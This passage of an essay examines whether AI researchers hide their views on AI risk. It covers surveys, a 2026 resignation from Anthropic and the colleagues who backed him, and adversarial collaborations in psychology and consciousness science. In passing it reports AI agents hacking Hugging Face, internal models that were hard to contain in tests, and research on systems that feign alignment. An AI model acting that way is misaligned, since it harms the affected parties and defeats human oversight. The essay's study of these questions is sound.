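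Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. The strongest correlation between knowing a safety term and holding a sceptical belief was −0.30, so familiarity accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in answers. Knowing the terms was almost uncorrelated with thinking that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

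Causation could also run the other way, because people who find a subject silly seldom read about it. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded Field's study. They knew the terms and shared the concern, which would produce some correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

Field included a small experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly gave each participant one of four passages to read. Three warned about future technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation from a respected scientist might have had more effect. But the passages were short, and only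 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

He found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to say that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that others overstated the risks. Those who thought of it as an agent tended to reject all three claims. Loyalty to a camp could explain why these beliefs go together, but so could ordinary reasoning, since anyone who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally expect people to be able to switch it off.

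The clusters were also loose. Of Field's respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They would have trouble finding a camp in a public argument that accepted both views.

### Guesses about colleagues

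Coalition pressure depends partly on what researchers think their colleagues believe, but most surveys cover only respondents' own opinions. AI Impacts went further and asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Of these, 44 per cent said "not much", 46 per cent "a moderate amount" and 10 per cent "a lot". AI Impacts did not ask whether they expected such machines earlier or later than their colleagues did, so the answers can't show whether respondents misjudged their colleagues' views.

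AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, asked more useful questions in a spring 2024 survey. About 125 alignment researchers rated their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Each statement came in two forms, one beginning "I think" and the other "I think the community believes". Comparing the answers shows whether researchers know what their colleagues think.

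Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on several subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They mostly rejected the idea that AI safety and capability are mutually exclusive goals, but predicted that others would accept it. They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they thought their colleagues were. They also overestimated by about two and a half times how much the community valued high intelligence in a researcher, compared with qualities such as hard work and ability to collaborate.

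The surveyed researchers underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. This is pluralistic ignorance, though Berg and colleagues describe it as a false consensus effect. The researchers thought the typical safety researcher was gloomier, stricter and more impressed by cleverness than the respondents actually were.

The same respondents predicted very well which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected tests of AI systems and studies of models' inner workings to be more popular than theoretical work. Everyone can see these preferences in papers, job advertisements and grants. But researchers may guess their colleagues' views on AI timelines or capabilities work from whoever talks most about those topics. A few vocal people with short timelines could then mislead everyone else, even if nobody was afraid to disagree.

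Fear could have produced the same pattern. A safety researcher who expected AGI in 15 years but thought everyone else expected it in four might have kept quiet to avoid seeming complacent. Some written comments did describe the community as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading thinkers, according to a summary that Berg and colleagues made with a language model. But the survey had no question about holding back opinions, so it can't show how often this happened.

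The sample is another reason for caution. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everybody through a post on the forum LessWrong and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. They compared people's guesses about the whole community with the opinions of the 125 who replied. If researchers with short timelines were too busy to reply, the sample would underrepresent them, and the guesses could have been right about the community despite not matching the sample. The five-point scale is also a problem, because someone who knows that the community is evenly split can only express this by choosing the middle. Berg and colleagues suggest letting people predict the full range of answers next time.

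The result about timelines is now out of date. The five years that respondents had in mind end in spring 2029, and many safety researchers have since moved their dates much closer. The AI 2027 forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A safety researcher who guesses today that most colleagues expect AGI by 2029 may well be right. If so, the people who now misjudge how common their views are could be those with short timelines who still think they are in the minority, but nobody can know without asking the paired questions again.

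### Comparing what people say in public and in private

None of these surveys measures a gap between private and public opinion, because none compares respondents' answers with what they have said in public. Suppose 40 per cent of researchers privately see a serious risk of extinction, but only 5 per cent have ever said so publicly. The other 35 per cent may be afraid of how their colleagues would react, but they may also never make public statements about anything, or work on medical imaging and have no reason to raise the subject. Anonymous remarks by laboratory staff in the press have the same limitation, because readers can't compare them with what those people say under their own names.

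Research in other fields has measured the gap between public and private opinions more directly. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Dora Zhao, Diyi Yang and Michael Bernstein, 2025) compared what members of political communities on Reddit posted publicly with the opinions they gave privately in a survey. The survey collected 627 responses from 108 people, covering 11 topics and 33 communities. Among people who thought they were in the minority, about 73 per cent kept quiet. As a group, they were half as likely to post their opinion as people who thought they were in the majority.

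The comparison between the two groups is more informative than the 73 per cent, because many people who felt they were in the majority also kept quiet. Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory predicts the difference between the groups. But Reddit users usually write under invented names and risk little more than rude replies. AI researchers who speak under their own names have more to lose, though they also have professional reasons to speak.

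Cory Clark and colleagues (2024) studied people in a position more like that of AI researchers in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. They interviewed 41 professors to identify ten conclusions that psychologists consider taboo, several of them about differences between groups of people. They then asked 470 professors how confident they were that each conclusion was true and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it. For every conclusion, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others were completely certain that it was false.

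Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. Someone who read only psychologists' public statements would therefore underestimate how many accept these conclusions. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones. Almost all the professors worried about social penalties for saying what they believed, but most opposed punishing colleagues for controversial findings, so they may have feared each other more than they needed to.

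Clark and colleagues relied on professors' own reports of their reluctance and did not check them against lectures or papers, so the professors may have exaggerated their caution or their courage. The study shows that the people who keep quiet in a field can be concentrated on one side of a question, which would distort what the public hears from that field, but it does not show that the taboo conclusions are true.

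In 2020, Critch and Krueger proposed studying self-censorship among AI researchers. It is unclear whether anyone has done the study they proposed, or has matched researchers' private answers to their public statements. The surveys by UCL, AI Impacts, Field and AE Studio did neither.

### A test for AI researchers

To compare private answers with public statements, investigators would start with researchers who have a public record, such as interviews, posts or signatures on open letters. They would write a short list of claims on which the camps differ, such as that language models can solve problems unlike any in their training data, or that talk of extinction helps AI companies raise money. People who had not seen the survey answers would rate each researcher's public position on every claim from 0 to 10. The researchers would rate their private positions using the same wording and scale,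 and estimate the average answer in their own camp.

If coalition pressure is at work, researchers in both camps should give answers closer to the rival camp's in private than in public. Suppose that, on a scale of how dangerous AI is, safety researchers average 8 in public and 6.5 in private, while sceptics average 2 in public and 3.5 in private. The camps would be 6 points apart in public and 3 in private. If both groups answered 1.5 points higher in private, fear of their own camps could not explain it, because the safety researchers would be hiding how much they agreed with their allies. A general fear of sounding alarmist, like the one Brysse and colleagues suspected among climate scientists, would explain it better.

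The investigators would need to take the two measurements close together, because a sceptic who dismissed language models in 2024 and praises them in a 2026 survey may simply have changed their mind. The investigators would also need to include some claims in which employers have no stake.

The main obstacle is that such a study cannot be anonymous in the usual sense, because the investigators must know whose public statements to read. People who fear exposure may refuse to take part, or may repeat their public position. A list experiment avoids this problem, but it produces estimates for groups, not individuals. Half of a camp's members, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "my camp's critics are right about its central claim", so nobody has to say directly whether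 they agree with it. If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 30 per cent of the camp accept the sensitive statement.

This protection makes the estimates less precise. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, a list experiment with 800 people would have a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. An estimate of 30 per cent could mean anything from 16 to 44 per cent. Few camps in the AI debate have 800 members who would take part, so the method could detect widespread concealment but would probably miss a small amount.

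With respondents' permission, AI Impacts could compare their confidential answers to its 2023 survey with what they were saying publicly that autumn. Many agreed to be named as participants, including Yoshua Bengio, Jeff Clune and Roger Grosse, who have all spoken publicly about AI risk. Those who allowed the comparison would probably be the people whose answers differed least from their public statements. A small gap would therefore not prove much about their colleagues, but this bias could not easily explain a large one.

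## A resignation from Anthropic in 2026 and the colleagues who agreed

In September 2026 a researcher who had just left Anthropic said senior people in the AI industry sounded calmer in public than in private. Several of his former colleagues responded under their own names. Comparing their responses with their statements from earlier years helps separate opinions they had not shared publicly before from those they were now repeating more forcefully, though it is a crude substitute for the study of self-censorship that Critch and Krueger proposed.

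### The thread and the replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that those who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this could happen by the end of the decade. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

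This is a mild accusation of preference falsification. Coxon said that executives describe the danger in gentler words in public than they do among colleagues, not that they deny it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him the same evening. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert links to both men's posts in his essay *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). The posts were made about 83 minutes apart, according to the timestamps in their X identification numbers.

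Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. He also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This supports Coxon's accusation better than Hubinger's personal estimate does, because it concerns the senior people Coxon was describing. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) reports that Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

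OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote, "This is a time that calls for extreme caution", according to paddo. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the laboratories should slow down. The companies' official responses were blander. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Then, on 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

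These people agreed less closely than the headlines suggested. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, and gave no probability. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A researcher who expects the danger to begin in 2032 could agree with Hubinger but not with Coxon.

Marks's phrase was looser still. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes are supposed to be as bad as extinction. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and vulnerability of whatever is exposed to it, and he complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. The complaint is fair, because one person who says 10 per cent may be thinking of a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus, and another of a model that seizes control by itself. Those hazards would need different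 remedies, and evidence that reassured one person might be irrelevant to the other.

### Agreement about the danger but not about stopping

Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's warning left the public anxious and unsure what to do. In his sixth post he did write that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but he did not say who would impose the ban or what would end it.

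Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the day before his CNN interview. According to paddo, it opens with two of Coxon's worries: AI that improves itself and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had said that nobody should begin the last stage of the race "from a private company's Slack", but in Amodei's plan Anthropic sets its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch.

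The blogger concludes that Amodei agreed about the danger, recommended the opposite response and gave up nothing by agreeing. "Opposite" is too strong, since going slower is between racing and stopping. In *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the statements that chief executives made that week as calls for a slowdown. Still, Amodei's concession was partial, since he granted that the danger was real but denied that it obliged Anthropic to stop.

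He may simply have believed this. Coxon himself wrote in his fourth post that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly". An executive might put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent if Anthropic keeps developing AI and 30 per cent if it stops and leaves the work to less careful rivals. That executive could accept everything Coxon said about the danger and still think it right to continue.

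The decision rests on a five-point gap between two guesses, and everyone at the company has a financial and career stake in which guess is larger. A small, sincere bias would be enough to reverse the decision. Coxon thought he had noticed such a bias, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. This is one man's impression after a few months in the company, but it concerns the belief that supports Anthropic's case for continuing.

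Anthropic's staff could say that AI is dangerous without much risk to themselves, because the company's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and it recruits people who share the worry. It would have been riskier to say that Anthropic should not be in the AI race at all, and Hubinger and Amodei did not say that. But both still worked there, and someone who had come to believe it might already have left.

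### Was it a preference cascade?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, and paddo agrees, arguing that a private belief became public because "enough people with badges confirmed it at once". In Granovetter's threshold model, a cascade requires people who already held the view, had kept it private, and spoke because others had. The first question is whether the people who replied had kept their view private.

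In a 2023 interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. He also signed the extinction statement that year. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". He has since become known for that figure, and the Substack essay *On AI Doom* lists it beside the estimates of Musk and Hinton. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that in June 2026 Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation.

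Hubinger's worries dated back to at least 2019, when he was lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper described how a trained system might pretend to share its makers' goals until it no longer needed to. In November 2025 he published the essay *Alignment Remains a Hard, Unsolved Problem* on LessWrong.

Fortune (2026) reports on an open letter from July that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. Jeremy Hadfield, a product manager at Anthropic, wrote in an attached statement that the pace of AI puts pressure on laboratories to cut corners on safety. Coxon made nearly the same point to Axios two months later, after resigning.

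| Person | Public record before 8 September 2026 | Response to Coxon |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe (2023); 25% that things go very badly (2025) | Agrees more than he disagrees; rejects halting training |
| Evan Hubinger | Research on deceptive AI from 2019; alignment "unsolved" (2025) | Over 10% chance within a decade that AI kills everyone; no plan yet for superintelligence |
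| Jakub Pachocki | Signed the July 2026 letter on pacing | Calls for "extreme caution" |

These three had been mostly open about the danger. Hubinger was blunter, since "kill all humans" cannot be read more mildly, and he applied his general view of the problem to his own employer. It is unclear whether he had published a percentage before.

The timing also gives the cascade theory little support. A few hours before Coxon's thread, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), so he cannot have been responding to Coxon's thread. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers and traced the change in mood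 to the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained new safety measures by saying that the company had always promised to act if a model's abilities outran safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the same events frightened everybody that summer, they would have spoken at about the same time even if none of them had been waiting for others to speak first.

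Mowshowitz could answer that the cascade began with the July letter and that Coxon only sped it up. This is possible, since a letter with 1,100 names is what the organisers of the 2023 statement had hoped would make others feel safer about speaking. But the best evidence of a cascade would be later speakers who had more to lose or had never said anything of the kind. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, and worrying about catastrophe is more or less their job. A better case would be a group of engineers outside the safety teams who had never mentioned extinction in public and then wrote, in the week after the thread, that they had feared it for years. There may have been such people, but the well-known replies did not come from them.

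Coxon's narrower charge, about softened phrasing, holds up better. "Really, really badly" can describe a dictatorship or a collapsed economy as well as extinction, so Amodei was softening his words only if he meant extinction in particular. His public statements don't show whether he did. Even if Coxon is right, the executives were trying to sound sensible to journalists, investors and politicians. The AI safety camp would have welcomed blunter language, so their caution looks more like the climate scientists' fear of sounding dramatic than like loyalty to a camp.

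It is also unclear how many people Coxon was speaking for. Lambert thinks that many employees of the leading laboratories share Coxon's views, but is not sure they are a majority. Marks's remark about senior staff is only an impression. A laboratory that advertises its caution, as Anthropic does, will also attract people who were already afraid of AI. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Coxon, while still at school, came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. Agreement among Anthropic's employees is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same agreement would be among people who had joined for other reasons.

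Lambert goes further and says that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic find people at the two companies out of touch and full of "a religious energy". He thinks this distorts their forecasts, although he grants that they have repeatedly been right about AI progress. He believes self-improvement will run into human bottlenecks and yield less than they expect. Sincere bias is especially hard to tell from good evidence here, because the people who work in that atmosphere are also the ones who have used the unreleased models.

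### What critics said about Coxon

The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied on X that he was surprised Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. paddo, citing the Daily Caller, says he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. These accounts conflict, but in all three he was new to the company.

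Coxon's few weeks at Anthropic, after a longer time at OpenAI, were enough to learn what colleagues say in private, and Marks and Benton confirmed his account. But such a short stay is a poor basis for judging whether a company behaves responsibly, and Coxon offered little on that point. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what pressure would do in future. Yet his thread said that neither company was currently acting responsibly. The two statements are consistent only if racing is irresponsible in itself, which Amodei disputes.

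Other critics pointed to the planning behind the thread. Eighteen minutes before it appeared, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes of its posting. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety advocates in advance and asked them to spread the news. He calls this normal practice and doubts that anyone involved expected the thread to reach so many people. Somebody who plans a press launch may still be telling the truth. But the speed of the earliest support is almost no evidence of a cascade, because people who knew about the thread in advance could have had their replies ready. It is unclear whether Hubinger knew.

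Some of the criticism was personal. Lambert writes that several factions made a scapegoat of Coxon, using details of his account and his private life. Gizmodo ran an article headlined *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Others defended him. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher", and established scientists vouched for his intentions. Both sides were arguing about whether Coxon counted as a proper expert, the kind of dispute Gieryn describes. Lambert's defence carries more weight than most because he considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, yet still wrote that Coxon was acting "genuinely and with good intentions". Marcus, another critic of such warnings, had also accepted that Coxon was sincere.

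Colleagues can see from the attacks what may happen to them if they speak out. But coalition pressure comes from people whose goodwill a person needs, and much of the mockery came from people who had never been on Coxon's side.

The last objection was that warnings of this kind serve the companies. Axios reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour the largest firms. Benthall notes that the new alarm arrived when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, since he still held shares in OpenAI.

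Hubinger's reply does not fit the theory well, because a company that wants investors would be unlikely to tell them that it has no plan for controlling what it is building. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the reply more shocking than the resignation itself and called his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport). Advertisements do not usually provoke that reaction. The Axios reporters had talked with dozens of people inside these companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened, but they also warn that such vague statements "are impossible to validate or appraise". An employer can profit from an employee's sincere fear, so showing that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere does not fully answer the critics.

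### Leike, contracts and shares

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is the natural comparison. He had led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post reached 6 million views, while Coxon's reached 169 million within five days. According to paddo, the difference lies in the replies, because earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the company. Leike's was a partial exception, since Altman answered publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

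The two men had made different complaints. Leike described how OpenAI had treated his team, which he said had struggled to get enough computing power. Any colleague who endorsed this would have been accusing OpenAI of neglect. Hubinger endorsed the part of Coxon's thread about what people in the industry believe, and Anthropic had been saying much the same about itself for years, so agreeing with Coxon was less risky. Leike also joined Anthropic within weeks, so his new employer stood to benefit from his criticism of the old one.

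In 2024 OpenAI's staff also had a more concrete reason to keep quiet. On the weekend of Leike's departure, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign, although he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company released former employees from the promise. In July 2024 one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained a promise not to disparage the company, and said that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

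That June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such promises, create an anonymous channel for concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. Of the seven signatories who had left OpenAI, five gave their names, while all four who still worked there signed anonymously. Current and former staff had many of the same friends in the AI safety camp, so this difference suggests that the current staff feared their employer. Eleven people are too few to prove it, but the contrast with 2026 is large, when Hubinger, Marks and Benton all wrote under their own names while they worked at Anthropic.

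The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it mainly protects people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal. California has since filled part of the gap. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and forbids large developers from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and they can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company. The law probably would not have protected Coxon, both because he worked on pretraining and because he posted publicly on X. It is also poorly suited to his main complaint, that the entire industry is moving too fast.

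Owning shares can restrain people who have signed no agreement and broken no rule. Coxon had little to lose financially compared with colleagues who had been at Anthropic for years and whose shares would soon be easy to sell. If a halt in training would lower the value of those shares, their owners have a reason to resist the case for a halt, even if no friend or manager mentions it. This financial motive predicts what happened in September about as well as camp loyalty does. Anthropic's staff endorsed the warning about danger, which investors had been hearing for years, but did not take up the proposal to stop.

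One could separate the two explanations by looking at people who have the same friends but no shares, such as safety researchers at universities and non-profits. If they call for a halt much more often than equally worried company employees, money or employment is more likely to be what holds the employees back. The comparison would need care, because people who favour a halt may refuse to work for these companies.

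### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. It said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

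Some of these unnamed employees had thus gone further than Hubinger and Amodei had under their own names ten weeks earlier. One would expect this if people at the laboratories privately favour stopping and dare not say so, but also if they had spent the autumn testing more alarming models and changed their minds.

Anonymous sources can't show which of these happened. "Many" might mean thirty people or a thousand, in companies that employ thousands. The employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't, and a reporter looking for a story about fear will hear more from them. Readers can't look up what these sources wrote in September, or learn whether they work on safety, on products or in sales. Some sources may want to influence an internal argument about a particular release. None of this makes the report wrong, and the companies did not dispute in their answers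 that the concern exists.

Some of these employees will eventually leave. If they then repeat their doubts under their own names, as five of the former OpenAI employees did in 2024, fear of their employer was probably one reason they hadn't done so earlier.

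## What happens when opponents work together under agreed rules

The colleagues who backed Coxon chose what to say and when, so it is hard to tell how much any of them conceded by agreeing. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and report a study together, on terms they set before they know the results. Each side states in advance what it expects and what would count against its view. If someone then refuses to change their mind, readers can compare that refusal with what the person said beforehand.

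### Kahneman's rules

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), the psychologists Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published rules for joint projects between opponents, based on a protocol by Kahneman, and presented the method as new. Four months later, Mellers and colleagues printed an apology because three other psychologists had done the same thing in 1988.

Two opponents who are tempted to attack each other's papers agree to run a joint study instead. If they disagree deeply, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter. The opponents look for results that would change their minds at least a little, and say how they would interpret a result they didn't expect. The arbiter writes this down, collects the data and keeps control of them. Everyone accepts that the first study will settle nothing, so each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.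 They then publish a single paper, with separate discussions of an agreed length if they still disagree. If one side withdraws, the arbiter can publish with the other and explain what happened.

The written record is meant to prevent theorists from restating their predictions afterwards. A theorist who denies that the theory made a prediction has to explain why it is in the arbiter's notes.

Mellers and colleagues wrote the rules after a dispute about a fictional woman called Linda, who is bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was partly to blame, because in a phrase like "we invited friends and colleagues" it includes people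 who are only one or the other. He proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, the average was 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman had predicted. These students had also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig proposed dropping that question, and the averages became 21.4 and 21.8, so the error disappeared. Kahneman called this a complete surprise. He proposed a third experiment with five extra questions, and the error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8.

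Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override the mental shortcut he blamed for it, but neither adopted the other's theory. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a title closer to Kahneman's view than to Hertwig's.

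Kahneman had more success with a dispute about whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond $200,000, after prompting 33,391 employed adults on their phones to report how they felt. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers looked for the plateau in Killingsworth's data and found it only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

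They also identified each side's mistake. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions on which most well-off people scored near the maximum, so the questions could detect misery but couldn't distinguish contentment from delight. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the two opposite bends cancelled out.

Both men conceded fully, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Both accepted one large set of existing data as the best available, and they could attribute their mistakes to standard practice in social science rather than to carelessness. Kahneman was also in his late eighties and had a Nobel Prize, so he had about as little to fear as Hinton did. Killingsworth and colleagues say they were lucky to find such a close match between the two studies. Deaton took no part, and according to a note in the paper, readers should not assume that he agrees.

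### The consciousness experiments

In 2018, the Cogitate Consortium set out to test theories of consciousness that had founders, followers and rival schools. That makes the dispute over those theories more like the one between camps in the AI debate than Hertwig and Kahneman's disagreement about one mental error was.

Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, holds that we become conscious of something when a network of brain regions, especially at the front, broadcasts it across the brain. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. The theory's supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

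Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral scientists agreed on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. The neutral scientists then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, recorded their brain activity with three techniques, and analysed the data. The workspace theory predicted a brief burst of activity, called ignition, at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain, with different areas firing in step, for as long as the picture stayed.

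Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that both theories got some things right and failed on something important. Activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the picture, but the sustained synchrony did not appear. The front of the brain produced a burst of activity when the picture appeared but generally not when it vanished, even though the viewer's experience had changed. Activity there also showed whether the viewer was looking at a face or an object, but not which face.

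According to the Bernstein Network, a German neuroscience organisation, all the researchers had agreed beforehand to accept the outcome. Both sides accepted the data but disputed their importance. Tononi's side wrote that the results supported their main claim about the back of the brain. They granted that the synchrony prediction had failed, but said this was quite possibly because there were too few electrodes, and complained that the analysis had departed from the agreed plan for choosing recording sites. In their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, Dehaene's side stressed the predictions that had come true, including the burst at the start. Dehaene was still presenting ignition as a key prediction of the theory in a lecture the following February, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026).

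The complaint about electrodes has substance, although complaints made only after losing invite suspicion. The visual areas that mattered for the synchrony prediction had 12 electrodes, compared with 472 at the front of the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues had named this limitation themselves. The theorists have also agreed to another test. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. Dehaene's prediction about ignition when a picture appears passed, so he can reasonably keep teaching it. The missing second burst is harder to explain away, because the same technique found such bursts elsewhere in the brain.

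Nobody seems to have changed sides. Oscar Ferrante told The Transmitter (2025) that people rarely change their minds and that this had not been the aim. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who was not involved, told The New York Times (2025) that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". On that view, an adversarial collaboration is for people who have not yet chosen a theory.

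While the test was still in peer review, a third group tried to discredit one of the theories as unscientific. The consortium had presented its results in New York in June 2023, and newspapers covered them widely, partly because they settled a 25-year-old bet between a philosopher and a neuroscientist. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper harshly for *Nature* in July and posted his review online in August. He then helped write an open letter, published in September with 124 signatories, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

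The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted by ScienceAlert, compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that both sides worried about the public. The signatories feared the theory would influence medical and ethical decisions, and their critics feared the accusation would discredit the whole field.

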